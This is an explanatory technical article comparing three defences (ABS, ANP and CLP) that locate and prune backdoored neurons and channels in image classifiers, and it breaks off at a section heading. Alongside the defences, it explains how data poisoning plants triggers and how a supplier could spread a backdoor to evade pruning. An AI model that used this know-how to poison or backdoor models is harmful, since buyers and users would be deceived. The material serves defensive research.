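# Locating backdoored channels and neurons in a trained network: ABS, ANP and CLP compared

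## Backdoors, channels and the inspector's three jobs

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a neural network. The network works as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but when the input contains a certain pattern, the trigger, it returns an answer that an attacker chose in advance, the target label. Researchers have studied backdoors mostly in image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list.

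The danger arises because many users pay someone else to train their networks or download finished models, since training takes a lot of data and computing power. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, pointed out that either route lets a stranger set the weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. Using third-party weights is widespread. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, cite an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants did so.

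Someone who has a suspect network can look for the backdoor inside it. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduces Artificial Brain Stimulation, which sets single neurons to different values and records the output. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) introduces ANP, which slightly disturbs the network's internal units and removes the most sensitive ones. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) introduces CLP, which ranks the units by a quantity computed from the weights alone.

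### How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

Gu and colleagues started with a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset with 99.5% accuracy. They copied a random share of the training images, brightened a single pixel or, in other runs, a small group of pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies the label they wanted, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. Training adjusts the weights to make the network's answers match the labels. If an original 7 is labeled 7 and a copy with the bright pixel is labeled 3, the network can fit both labels only by using the pixel.

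Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) explain in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* that the trigger should become a sufficient condition for the target label but not a necessary one. If the network predicted the target label only when the trigger was present, it would fail on clean images of the target class, and the owner would notice.

In their MNIST experiment, Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of source digit and target digit. The backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without the backdoor, and in some cases slightly below it. On images with the bright pixel, the backdoored networks gave the attacker's label more than 99.9% of the time. A buyer who tests a delivered model on held-out clean images would therefore not detect the backdoor, because those images don't contain the trigger.

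The same method worked on photographs of American road signs. The backdoored detectors classified more than 90% of stop signs with a trigger sticker the size of a Post-it note as speed-limit signs. The detector backdoored with a yellow square averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

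The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has doctored, $\rho = |D_p|/|D|$, where $D_p$ is the doctored part and $D$ the whole set. It can be tiny. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) backdoored face-recognition systems with around 50 doctored images in a training set of about 600,000, less than 0.01%, and the trigger worked more than 90% of the time.

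Published poisoning rates aren't always comparable, because papers use different denominators. Zheng and colleagues divide the number of doctored images by the size of the whole training set, as in the formula above. Dunnett and colleagues divide it by the number of clean images, so a rate of 10% by the first method is about 11% by the second. Wu and Wang report a rate of 80% for two of their attacks, but this means 80% of the images in the target class, or 8% of the whole training set if there are ten equal classes.

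### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Researchers judge both attacks and repairs by two numbers. Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the network assigns the target label, excluding images that already belong to the target class. An effective backdoor has high ACC and high ASR, and a good repair brings ASR close to zero while barely changing ACC.

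In a typical example, Wu and Wang planted a BadNets backdoor in ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Before any repair, the network had an ACC of 93.73% and an ASR of 99.97%.

The exclusion in the definition of ASR matters because a photograph of a plane, the target class in that experiment, should be labelled "plane" even with the trigger on it, whether or not a backdoor exists. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for ASR without the exclusion. By that formula, a network with no backdoor would score about 10% on ten equal classes, which could be mistaken for an incomplete repair. Even with the exclusion, such a network would not score quite zero. A network with 94% accuracy mislabels 6% of images, and if those mistakes spread evenly over the nine wrong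 labels, about 0.7% of non-plane images are labelled "plane". An ASR below 1% on CIFAR-10 is thus about as low as a repair can be expected to go.

### The attacks behind the names

The same few attacks recur in the results tables for ANP and CLP, usually under abbreviations.

- BadNets puts a small fixed patch on the image, for instance a 3×3 checkerboard in one corner, and changes the label of the poisoned training images.
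- Blend, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a fixed pattern faintly into the whole picture, again with a changed label.
- SIG, from Barni and colleagues, adds faint sine-wave stripes, and only to training images that already belong to the target class, so that every label stays correct.
- The clean-label attack (CLA in some tables, CLB in others) comes from Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. The poisoned images keep plausible labels but are hard to classify, which pushes the network to rely on the trigger.
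- The input-aware backdoor (IAB), from Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, uses a different trigger for every image, and a trigger made for one image does not work on another.
- WaNet warps the whole picture very slightly and adds no pattern at all.
- SSBA, the sample-specific backdoor attack, hides a barely visible pattern that differs from image to image.

Keeping the labels correct makes the attack harder. In Barni and colleagues' MNIST tests, the success rate fell quickly once fewer than a fifth of the target-class images carried the signal. Triggers that change from image to image make defence harder, because several older defences assume one fixed trigger that works on every image and try to reconstruct it. Nguyen and Tran designed their attack to challenge that assumption.

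Liu and colleagues call any backdoor a "trojan", but the "Trojan" row in Zheng and colleagues' tables refers to a specific 2018 attack, in which the attacker tunes the trigger to excite chosen neurons and then retrains the network.

Most of these attacks come in an all-to-one form, in which every triggered image should get the same target label. In an all-to-all attack, the target depends on the true class. The usual rule moves each label up by one, so class 3 becomes class 4 and the last class wraps round to the first. An all-to-all network has to recognise the object correctly before it can give the prescribed wrong answer, so its ASR tends to stay near its clean accuracy. Wu and Wang's input-aware networks fit this pattern: the all-to-one version had an ASR of 98.49%, while the all-to-all version had an ASR of 92.88% and an ACC of 94.10%.

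### Channels, ReLU and batch normalisation

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters, each a block of weights, over its input. At every position, it multiplies the filter's weights by the input values beneath them, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. The results for one filter form a grid of numbers called a feature map or channel. The first layer of Gu and colleagues' digit network has 16 filters of 5×5 weights and produces 16 channels, each a 24×24 grid. The second layer has 32 filters, and each spans all 16 of those channels, so it has 16×5×5 = 400 weights.

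The network then applies a simple function to each number the filters output. In the networks discussed here, this is normally ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A channel can therefore stay at or near zero for almost all clean images and become active only when a rare pattern appears.

Many modern networks put a further step, batch normalisation, between the filter and ReLU. It takes each channel's raw output $u$, subtracts the mean $\mu$, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies two trained numbers, a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$:

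$$z = \gamma\,\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are computed from the current batch of images. In a finished network they are stored constants, so the filter and the normalisation combine into one linear step whose effective weights are the filter's weights times $\gamma/\sigma$. Zheng and colleagues use this combined step to score a channel.

In networks with batch normalisation, Wu and Wang's ANP perturbs $\gamma$ and $\beta$ instead of the filter's weights and bias. Multiplying a filter's weights and bias by 1.4 while the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the batch also multiplies $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by 1.4, so the normalisation cancels the scaling and nothing changes downstream.

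Pruning a channel means setting its filter's weights to zero. The channel then outputs the same constant for every image, so it gives later layers no information about whether a trigger is present. Wu and Wang keep the bias when they prune, to avoid extra harm to clean accuracy.

"Neuron" means different things in the three papers. Liu and colleagues rewrite each convolutional layer as an equivalent fully connected one, so every position in every feature map counts as a separate neuron. The first layer of the digit network then has 16×24×24 = 9,216 neurons, and ABS probes them individually. Wu and Wang (ANP) and Zheng and colleagues (CLP) also use "neuron" in places, but their methods prune whole channels, of which the same layer has 16. Wu and Wang count 4,810 neurons in this sense in ResNet-18, against about 11 million weights, and they say ANP can work with very little data because this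 number is so small.

### What the defender has to work with

In all three papers, the defender receives the network from someone else. The defender has the weights and architecture, and can run the network on any image and change anything inside it. The defender does not have the training data, so defences that search a dataset for poisoned images cannot be used. The defender also has no triggered images and does not know the target label.

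ABS needs at least one clean image per label, so at least ten for CIFAR-10. Wu and Wang use 500 for ANP by default and also test it with 50. CLP needs none.

A defender in this position cannot measure ASR. The papers can report it because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves and kept the triggers. The defender can measure ACC, but only roughly with so few images. On 500 images, an accuracy near 94% has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is as large as many of the accuracy losses that the papers report. Ten images are too few to give a useful estimate.

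### Deciding, locating, removing

An inspector may want to know whether the network has a backdoor, which channels carry it, or how to remove it. Abbasi and colleagues similarly distinguish detection, localisation and repair, but they use "localisation" to mean estimating the trigger, while the methods here locate neurons or channels.

ABS provides evidence for deciding whether a network has a backdoor, identifies the suspect neurons and reconstructs a trigger, but it does not repair the network. ANP uses clean images to find sensitive channels and prunes them, without determining whether the network had a backdoor. CLP also locates and removes channels without determining this, but it uses only the network's weights.

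ANP and CLP both assume that a backdoor exists. Given a clean network, either method will still rank the channels and may well prune some of them. Wu and Wang found that ANP's perturbations also affect clean networks, though much more weakly than backdoored ones. A list of pruned channels is therefore not evidence of an attack, and someone who needs to accuse a supplier, or choose between two, needs a method that can also give a negative result.

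Removing a backdoor takes more than detecting it. An inspector can detect a backdoor from one responsible neuron, if they can build a working trigger from it. But the trigger may act through several channels, and the ones left in place can be enough to keep the backdoor working.

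## Why a backdoor tends to concentrate in a few channels

In many of the networks that researchers have examined, a few channels carry most of the backdoor. Pruning can remove a backdoor without ruining the network only if a small part of the network carries it. This isn't guaranteed, because poisoned training adjusts millions of weights at once and could spread the hidden behaviour thinly across all of them.

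### What the poisoned data teaches the network

Liu and colleagues give the usual explanation in their ABS paper. A poisoned training set typically holds the same pictures with and without the trigger, under different labels, so the network has to use the trigger to fit both. Because the trigger is the same in every copy, pictures of cats, ships and trucks that carry it all produce the same correction during gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the network's errors. The trigger therefore becomes a strong feature of the target class, much as wings are a feature of planes. Liu and colleagues infer that one inner neuron, or a set of them, most likely represents this feature, and they call such neurons "compromised". When the unit is a whole feature map, the equivalent is a backdoor channel.

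Gu and colleagues trained on exact pairs of images, with and without the trigger, but the pairing isn't necessary. Wu and Wang replaced the originals with the triggered images. For their BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, they stamped the trigger on 5% of the images in each of the nine classes other than planes and relabelled them as planes, which left 7,250 "planes" and 4,750 images in every other class. The network then saw 250 ships with the trigger, labelled "plane", and 4,750 different ships without it, labelled "ship". The trigger is still the best predictor of which label a ship has.

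A simplified last layer shows how one channel can overrule everything else in the picture. Suppose the layer gives each label a score, which is a weighted sum of the channels that feed it, and the network returns the label with the highest score. One channel outputs 0 on every clean image and $a$ on every triggered one, and $w$ is its weight in the score of the target label $t$. If $z_j(x)$ is the score that label $j$ gets from all the other channels, a triggered image $x$ goes to the target label whenever

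$$w\,a > \max_{j \neq t} z_j(x) - z_t(x).$$

The right-hand side is the lead that the strongest rival label has over the target. Once $wa$ exceeds the largest such lead in a set of images, the network predicts the target label for every triggered image in that set. On clean images the channel contributes $w \times 0 = 0$, so errors on those images never reduce $w$. This is how a network can have an ASR near 100% and normal clean accuracy.

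The calculation shows why one channel can be enough, but not why training would concentrate the backdoor in one. Fifty channels that each supplied a fiftieth of $wa$ would work equally well. Liu and colleagues write only "most likely" at this step, and only experiments can show whether training does concentrate the backdoor.

Some independent evidence suggests that triggers are easy for networks to learn. *Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2022) reports from earlier work that the training loss falls much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in the first few epochs (passes through the training data). Wang, Ding and colleagues also found that the network learns the backdoor more slowly when the target label depends on the true class and the poisoning rate is low. A defence based on the difference in speed left such an attack with an ASR of 93.93% on a traffic-sign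 network.

The same process can happen without an attacker. When Liu and colleagues scanned networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 data, they found a few in which adding a small pattern to test images caused up to 80% of them to be classified under one label. In the examples they show, the label was "deer" and the pattern resembled antlers, because most deer pictures in CIFAR-10 have antlers. Any pattern that reliably appears with one label can become a dominant feature, and poisoning makes the match almost perfect. A channel that can override the others therefore isn't proof that anyone tampered with the network.

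### A ridge instead of a hill

Liu and colleagues describe the result geometrically. Each image produces a value for each neuron in a layer, so with two neurons, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, every image is a point on a plane. The score of a given label can be drawn as a height above that plane. The full activation space has one axis for each neuron in the layer.

In a clean network, similar images get similar activations and usually the same label, so a label's score is high only in one part of the plane, where it forms a hill. In Liu and colleagues' example of a backdoored network, the score for the target label "car" also has a sharp ridge where $\alpha$ is about 70, running the whole length of the $\beta$ axis. An ordinary picture of an airplane sits at $\alpha = 20$, $\beta = 0$. Moving $\alpha$ to 70 raises its score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2, and the network classifies it as a car. The same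 would happen at any other value of $\beta$. The backdoor has to have this shape because the attacker wants the trigger to work on every picture.

The score is high only for a range of values of $\alpha$, so to reproduce the backdoor, a tester has to find both the right neuron and a value in that range. A ridge of high scores that crosses the whole space can be reached from any starting image, which is why ABS needs only one image per label.

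Wang and colleagues prove a related result about the input image itself. They describe a patch trigger by a mask $m$, which is 1 at the pixels the patch covers and 0 elsewhere, and a pattern $t$. The triggered version of an image $x$ is

$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies position by position. If the attack always succeeds and no other trigger works, there is exactly one region of triggered images, namely all $x$ with $Ax = b$, where $A$ is the diagonal matrix with the entries of $m$ and $b = At$. The idea is simple with three numbers per image. If the trigger sets the third number to $z_t$, then stamping it on any image moves that image straight onto the plane $z = z_t$, and every point on that plane gets the target label.

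ABS calls the region of triggered inputs a hyperplane, though it usually has fewer dimensions than a true hyperplane. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32×32×3 = 3,072 numbers. A 3×3 colour patch fixes 27 of them and leaves the other 3,045 free, so the region is a flat slice through the input space. A 3×3 filter placed over the patch receives the same 27 numbers in every triggered image and gives the same output, whatever the rest of the picture contains. A detector for a fixed patch can therefore be very simple.

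The theorem's conditions are strict, and real networks often break the second one. Liu and colleagues found that triggers reconstructed by ABS sometimes worked in a different place from the original, because the network responded to the pattern anywhere in the image. The theorem also concerns images, and by itself it doesn't establish how many channels detect the trigger. Wang and colleagues show neurons that activate strongly only when the trigger is present, but in that experiment they used a training method that confines the backdoor to certain neurons, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary training concentrates a backdoor on its own.

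### Channels that sleep until the trigger appears

Better evidence comes from networks backdoored by ordinary data poisoning. In 2017, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of their backdoored digit classifiers that seemed only to recognise the trigger. They had checked that the bottom right corner, where the trigger goes, is dark in every clean image, so a filter tuned to a bright spot there has nothing to respond to in normal use.

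The traffic-sign networks had no such filters in the early layers. Gu and colleagues suggest that signs, and the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles, so the network may build its detector over several layers. But in the last convolutional layer, they saw three groups of neurons that were active on triggered images and inactive on clean ones. The trigger did not affect the rest of the layer.

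BadNets also tests whether these groups matter, using a backdoored network trained on American signs and then retraining only its fully connected layers on Swedish signs, as a buyer might. The same groups activated on triggered Swedish signs. Scaling up the signal entering those groups a hundredfold cut accuracy on triggered signs from 61.6% to 30.8%, so the groups do drive the wrong answers. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4%, so the groups must have been at least slightly active on clean Swedish signs too.

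Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, turned the observation into a defence. They call a neuron "dormant" when its output after ReLU is zero, and their idea was that a network which can learn a backdoor without losing accuracy must have spare capacity, much of it in neurons that clean inputs leave dormant. They reproduced three published attacks:

- A face-recognition network, DeepID, trained on 1,283 people. The trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses, which made the network identify the wearer as a chosen person. Clean accuracy was 97.8%.
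- A speech network, AlexNet, which recognised spoken digits from pictures of their sound spectrum. The trigger was a noise pattern that moved each digit up by one. Clean accuracy was 99%, and the attack worked only 77% of the time even before any defence.
- A traffic-sign detector, Faster R-CNN, with a Post-it note as the trigger. The attacker only wanted a wrong answer, whichever it was. Clean accuracy was 85%.

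The defender runs clean validation images through the network and records the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer. The defender then prunes the channels one at a time, starting with the least active, and stops when clean accuracy drops by more than a set amount. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg chose the last convolutional layer because later layers encode features more sparsely, so pruning there has a larger effect.

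Pruning went through roughly three phases. The first channels pruned were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, and removing them changed nothing. Next came channels that only triggered inputs activated, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell sharply while clean accuracy held. After that, pruning reached the channels that clean inputs use, and accuracy began to fall. When the loss of clean accuracy was limited to 4%, ASR went from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The remaining ASR for traffic signs is higher partly because any misclassification counted as a success for the attacker.

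The backdoor's success rate collapsed only after the defender had pruned between 68% and 82% of the layer's channels. In a layer of 256 channels, such as the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, that would mean roughly 175 to 210 of them. The defender has to remove this many because ranking channels by how little they respond to clean images can't separate those that respond only to the trigger from those that do nothing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the backdoor ran through channels that clean inputs hardly use, but it doesn't show how many of them carried it. Later methods looked for a sharper test than inactivity for this reason.

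Dormancy also helps explain why retraining on clean data can fail to remove a backdoor. For a channel with output $h = \max(0, w^\top x + b)$, the derivative of $h$ with respect to the weights is $x$ when $w^\top x + b$ is positive and zero when it is negative. If every clean image leaves the channel below zero, the loss gradient for its weights is zero, so gradient descent doesn't change them and the detector survives. Retraining alone left the speech backdoor at 43.5% ASR and the traffic-sign backdoor at 92.1%, while pruning first and then retraining reduced these to 2% and 28.8%. On the face network, though, retraining alone cut ASR from 100% to 0%. Presumably the channels there were not quite dormant, or the retrained layers after them stopped passing on their signal.

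### Measuring a channel's response to the trigger

A researcher who has the trigger doesn't need to guess from inactivity. Zheng and colleagues defined the trigger-activated change (TAC) of a channel, the average change in its output when the trigger is added. For channel $k$ of layer $l$ and a set of test images $\mathcal{D}$,

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k^{(l)}(\mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\left\| F_k^{(l)}(x) - F_k^{(l)}(\delta(x)) \right\|_2 .$$

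$F_k^{(l)}(x)$ is the channel's feature map for image $x$, and $\delta(x)$ is the same image with the trigger added. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared differences over all positions in the map. If the trigger changes one position from 0 to 3, another from 0 to 4 and no others, the result for that image is $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$.

Zheng and colleagues computed TAC in a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10. In some layers, most channels had modest values and a few had extremely high ones. They treat these outliers as the likely backdoor channels. The outliers also tend to have a high Lipschitz bound, which CLP computes from the weights.

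TAC has limits even as a laboratory measure. It has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish a channel that the trigger switches on from one that it switches off. It is computed from the output before ReLU, so a channel that moves from −5 to −1 gets a high score although ReLU outputs zero both times. Larger feature maps add up more differences, so the values are comparable only within a layer. TAC also measures how strongly a channel reacts, which is not quite the same as how much the final answer depends on that channel. A defender can't use TAC at all, because they don't have the trigger.

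Any visible patch changes some activations, so a comparison with a clean network is useful. *UNIT* (2024) makes this comparison for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images. In the backdoored networks, the neurons identified as backdoor neurons had much higher activations on triggered images than on clean ones. In a clean network, adding the BadNets patch to the images left the two distributions indistinguishable. The shift in the backdoored networks is partly due to selection, since those neurons were chosen for their part in the backdoor, but the clean network shows that the patch alone doesn't cause it. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Koffas and colleagues, 2025) also found much higher TAC values in backdoored networks than in clean ones, across a range of attacks.

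### How many channels?

Liu and colleagues counted the compromised neurons in each network they scanned. ABS shortlists ten candidate neurons per network and tries to build a working trigger from each. They counted a candidate as compromised if its trigger's success rate was within five percentage points of the best of the ten. The average number of compromised neurons ranged from 2.0 for a VGG network on ImageNet to 8.0 for a face-recognition network. On CIFAR-10, the averages were between 3.1 and 5.3 across architectures.

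The counts of compromised neurons can't exceed ten, because ABS stops at ten candidates. ABS also treats each position in a feature map as a separate neuron, so several compromised neurons may belong to one channel. The two highest averages, 8.0 and 7.0, come from networks in which the attacker picked neurons to carry the backdoor and retrained the network around them, so they are weak evidence about ordinary poisoning. The counts still support the view that a backdoor can usually be triggered through more than one neuron. Liu and colleagues report that a trigger built from any one of the compromised neurons could make the network assign the target label to images of other classes.

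Wu and Wang removed neurons until the backdoor stopped working. They trained a small network on poisoned MNIST digits, with two convolutional layers (48 channels in total) and a fully connected layer of 512 neurons. Before pruning, it had 99.99% ASR and 99.34% ACC. They then ran ANP on different parts of this network and on a second, fully connected network, which started at 100% ASR and 98.08% ACC.

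| Network | Part that ANP could prune | Neurons removed | ASR after | ACC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Convolutional layers | 2 of 48 | 0.43% | 99.04% |
| Convolutional | Fully connected layer | 150 of 512 | 4.42% | 92.48% |
| Convolutional | All layers | 8 of 560 | 0.32% | 99.22% |
| Fully connected | All layers | 560 of 2,000 | 1.93% | 93.86% |

Both pruned convolutional channels were in the second layer. Removing them almost eliminated the backdoor and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, while removing 150 neurons from the next layer weakened the backdoor less and lowered accuracy by almost seven points. Wu and Wang conjecture that the neurons most closely tied to a simple trigger sit in the shallow layers. This would fit a bottleneck in which two channels detect the square in the corner and many neurons in the fully connected layer take input from them. The result comes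 from one small network, one simple trigger and ten digit classes, so it doesn't show that two channels would be enough in a larger network. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Wu and Wang had to prune about 5% of the neurons (around 240 of 4,810) before ASR became low. ANP may well remove more neurons than it needs to, so 240 is closer to an upper limit than a count of the neurons responsible for the backdoor.

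### What doesn't follow

Getting the target label by raising one neuron's activation shows that the neuron is sufficient to produce the backdoor's effect, while removing the backdoor by pruning a few channels shows that those channels are necessary for it. Neither result implies the other. For example, if five neurons can each trigger the target label, the other four can still do so after one is pruned.

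Not every backdoor works this way. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed that clean and backdoor behaviour can share the same neurons, in which case pruning inactive neurons removes the wrong ones. They point out that a ReLU channel can carry information in how strongly it fires as well as in whether it fires, so a backdoor can use a channel that is also active on clean images.

Backdoor channels may also help classify clean inputs. Gu and colleagues' scaling test lowered accuracy on clean signs, and even the two channels in the MNIST network contributed a few tenths of a point of clean accuracy. When Wu and Wang pruned ResNet-18 without ANP's perturbations, clean accuracy started to fall noticeably once they had removed more than 5% of the neurons, because the ranking mixed backdoor neurons with ones the network needs. A repair is therefore likely to lower clean accuracy, by an amount that depends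 on how well the method tells the two kinds of neuron apart.

### The premises

The causal argument rests on assumptions about the attack, and Liu and colleagues state most of them openly.

**There is one trigger for each target label.** A single detector is enough only because every poisoned image contains the same trigger. If the trigger changes from image to image, the argument is much weaker, although the backdoor may still be concentrated. The input-aware backdoor uses changing triggers, but ANP still cut its ASR from 98.49% to 0.88% by pruning alone, so the network had evidently learned something those triggers share.

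When a trigger is meant to work on every input, the ridge crosses the whole activation space because the target label has to win from any starting point. If the trigger is meant to work on only one class, or to give different classes different wrong labels, the network has to combine information about the trigger with information about the image's class, and there may be no single neuron that has the same effect on every image. The trigger detector may still be concentrated in a few channels. For example, Gu and colleagues found dedicated first-layer trigger filters in all-to-all networks, where each digit has its own target label.

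**Ordinary training does not push the network to spread the signal across channels.** It penalises wrong answers and, at most, large weights, regardless of which channels produce the answer, so a simple detector can form wherever it is easiest to learn. A supplier who controls the training can change that. This is the hardest of the assumptions to verify, because the buyer receives only the finished weights and cannot check how they were trained.

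ABS also relies on the assumption that stimulating a single neuron is enough to raise the target label's score. Liu and colleagues found that this held for the datasets, architectures and attacks they studied, but they warn that more advanced attacks may violate it.

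## Running ABS: stimulating one neuron at a time

ABS assumes that one neuron is enough to trigger the backdoor, so it tests neurons one at a time. It sets each inner neuron to a series of values, records the score of every label, and shortlists the neurons that raise one label's score on every picture. It then tries to build an image pattern that has the same effect, because a neuron is harmful only if an input can produce that effect. Liu and colleagues took the idea from electrical brain stimulation, in which researchers apply a current to chosen neurons and watch how the person or animal reacts.

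### A label's score as a function of one neuron

The tester runs the network on one clean image per label and stores all the activations. ABS then varies the activation $x$ of one neuron while holding every other neuron in the same layer at its stored value. Only the later layers have to be recomputed. The neuron stimulation function (NSF), written $Z_i(x)$, is the score of label $i$ as a function of $x$. Each combination of neuron, label and image has its own NSF.

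A tiny network with invented numbers shows what an NSF looks like. Let $x$ be the activation of neuron α, and let its only neighbour, β, have a stored activation of 2. Two neurons in the next layer, γ and θ, both have a weight of 1 from α. Their weights from β are −1 and −2, so after ReLU

$$\gamma(x) = \max(0,\, x-2), \qquad \theta(x) = \max(0,\, x-4).$$

Each is zero up to some value and then rises in a straight line. Liu and colleagues call the places where the line bends, here 2 and 4, turn points. A neuron κ one layer further on computes $\max(0,\, 2\gamma - 5\theta - 1)$, which works out as

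$$\kappa(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x \le 2.5 \\ 2x-5 & 2.5 \le x \le 4 \\ 15-3x & 4 \le x \le 5 \\ 0 & x \ge 5. \end{cases}$$

Between neighbouring turn points, γ and θ are linear in $x$, so their weighted sum is too. ReLU adds new turn points only where that sum crosses zero, here at $x = 2.5$ and $x = 5$, so the result is always piecewise linear. If κ has a positive weight in some label's score, that label's NSF has a sharp peak at $x = 4$, which is a cross-section of the ridge described in the previous section.

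An exact NSF requires finding every turn point. Each of the $N$ neurons in the next layer can add one, dividing the range of $x$ into about $N$ parts. Within each part, every neuron in the following layer can add another, giving about $N^2$, so the worst case after $k$ layers is $O(N^k)$. With 100 neurons per layer, three layers could produce a million turn points. Real networks have far fewer, but Liu and colleagues' exact algorithm still took hours on a complex network such as a ResNet.

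### Sampling instead of solving

ABS therefore tries different values of $x$, running the remaining layers and recording the scores for each one. An NSF is continuous and piecewise linear, so a modest number of well-placed samples can describe it.

ReLU outputs can't be negative but have no upper limit, so ABS first needs a rule for where to stop. It starts from the stored activation and moves in both directions. Going up, it samples until every label's curve has kept the same slope for several samples, then lengthens the steps exponentially to confirm that the slope stays constant. Going down, it checks evenly spaced points towards zero.

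Spacing is harder, because a narrow peak can fall between two samples. A tester who sampled κ at 0, 2.5 and 5 would get zero each time and miss the peak at 4. To catch such peaks, ABS adds samples wherever three neighbouring points on any label's curve are not close to a straight line. It also shifts the sampling points of different labels by a constant offset. Suppose a second label loses as much score as κ gains, and ABS samples it at 1, 3.5 and 6. The changes are 0, −2 and 0, which do not lie on a line, so ABS adds samples in that region and finds κ's peak as well. This works because all the labels depend on the same hidden neurons, so their curves tend to bend in the same places, but it doesn't guarantee that ABS finds every peak.

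Liu and colleagues describe this procedure for single positions in a feature map. In *AGNES*, Dhonthi, Eiermann and colleagues (2023) report that the ABS source code sets a whole feature map to the same value in convolutional layers. They object that no real picture would drive every position that high, so the test can exaggerate a channel's influence. This helps with later pruning, though, because the code identifies whole channels, the unit that ANP and CLP remove.

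### Choosing ten candidates

A neuron's lift for a label on one image is the peak of the NSF minus the label's original score. To reduce a neuron's lifts to a single number, ABS takes each label's smallest lift over the images that don't already belong to that label, then subtracts the second-largest of these values from the largest.

The table shows the calculation for three neurons and three images, using invented numbers. Only the labels "plane" and "bird" have any gain.

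| Neuron | Lift for "plane" (cat, ship, truck image) | Smallest | Lift for "bird" (cat, ship, truck image) | Smallest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 8, 10 | 8 | 7, 9, 8 | 7 | 1 |
| B | 12, 1, 11 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 7, 6, 8 | 6 | 1, 0, 2 | 0 | 6 |

Neuron C gets the highest score, although it never produces the largest lift. Neuron A raises "plane" and "bird" almost equally, so it probably represents something the two classes share, such as wings. Neuron B has a large effect on two images and almost none on the ship. A backdoor is supposed to work on every image and lead to one label, and only C behaves that way. ABS keeps the ten neurons with the highest scores.

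### Rebuilding the trigger

A harmless neuron can still score high if stimulation pushes it to values that no input produces. In a backdoored MNIST network, Liu and colleagues found a harmless neuron and a compromised one with similar NSFs. When they ran the network on every input, including triggered ones, the harmless neuron never rose above 1.8, a value at which it had no effect on the output. The trigger drove the compromised neuron to 10.4.

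ABS therefore searches for an input pattern that raises the candidate neuron to the dangerous value. Liu and colleagues expect this search to fail for harmless neurons, which share their inputs with many others, so that raising one also changes the rest. They call this confounding. A compromised neuron's activation should change almost independently of the others, because the trigger has to work whatever else the picture contains.

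With the mask $m$, pattern $t$ and altered image $\tilde{x}$ defined in the previous section, the search adjusts $m$ and $t$ by gradient descent to minimise

$$L = w_1 f_2 - w_2 f_1 + w_3\sum m - w_4\,\mathrm{SSIM}(x,\tilde{x}).$$

- $f_1$ is the candidate's activation on the altered image. The minus sign means that the search increases it.
- $f_2$ is the change in the activations of all the other neurons in the layer. Keeping it small recreates the conditions of the stimulation test, in which only one neuron moved.
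- $\sum m$ is the area of the pattern. This term matters for patches, where a pattern that covered the whole image would prove nothing.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how alike two images look. This term matters for image filters, which change every pixel.

If the mask area $\sum m$ exceeds a set limit, ABS adds a large penalty proportional to that area. In most experiments the limit was 6% of the image, or about 61 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image.

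The size limit matters more than the weights. On one architecture, Network in Network (NiN), Liu and colleagues varied $w_2$ and $w_3$ over several orders of magnitude without changing the average result, though raising $w_4$ from 10 to 100 ruined the result for filters. ABS often failed when the real trigger was much larger than the limit. With a 6% limit, the rebuilt pattern fooled the network on every image for triggers of up to 10% of the picture, but on only 33% of images for a trigger of 14%. When the limit was at least as large as the trigger, the pattern fooled the network on at least 85% of images. Liu and colleagues' claim that ABS is insensitive to trigger size therefore holds only if the tester, who does not know the trigger, sets the limit high enough.

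An Instagram filter has no fixed pattern that a mask could capture. Liu and colleagues tested two, Nashville, which makes a picture yellowish and raises its contrast, and Gotham, which makes it black and white with a bluish tint. For these filters, ABS learns a single layer of image processing. The layer stacks each image with the maximum, minimum and average of the pixels in a sliding window, and multiplies the stack by trainable weights. ABS can't reproduce a filter too complicated for one such layer.

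### From REASR to a verdict

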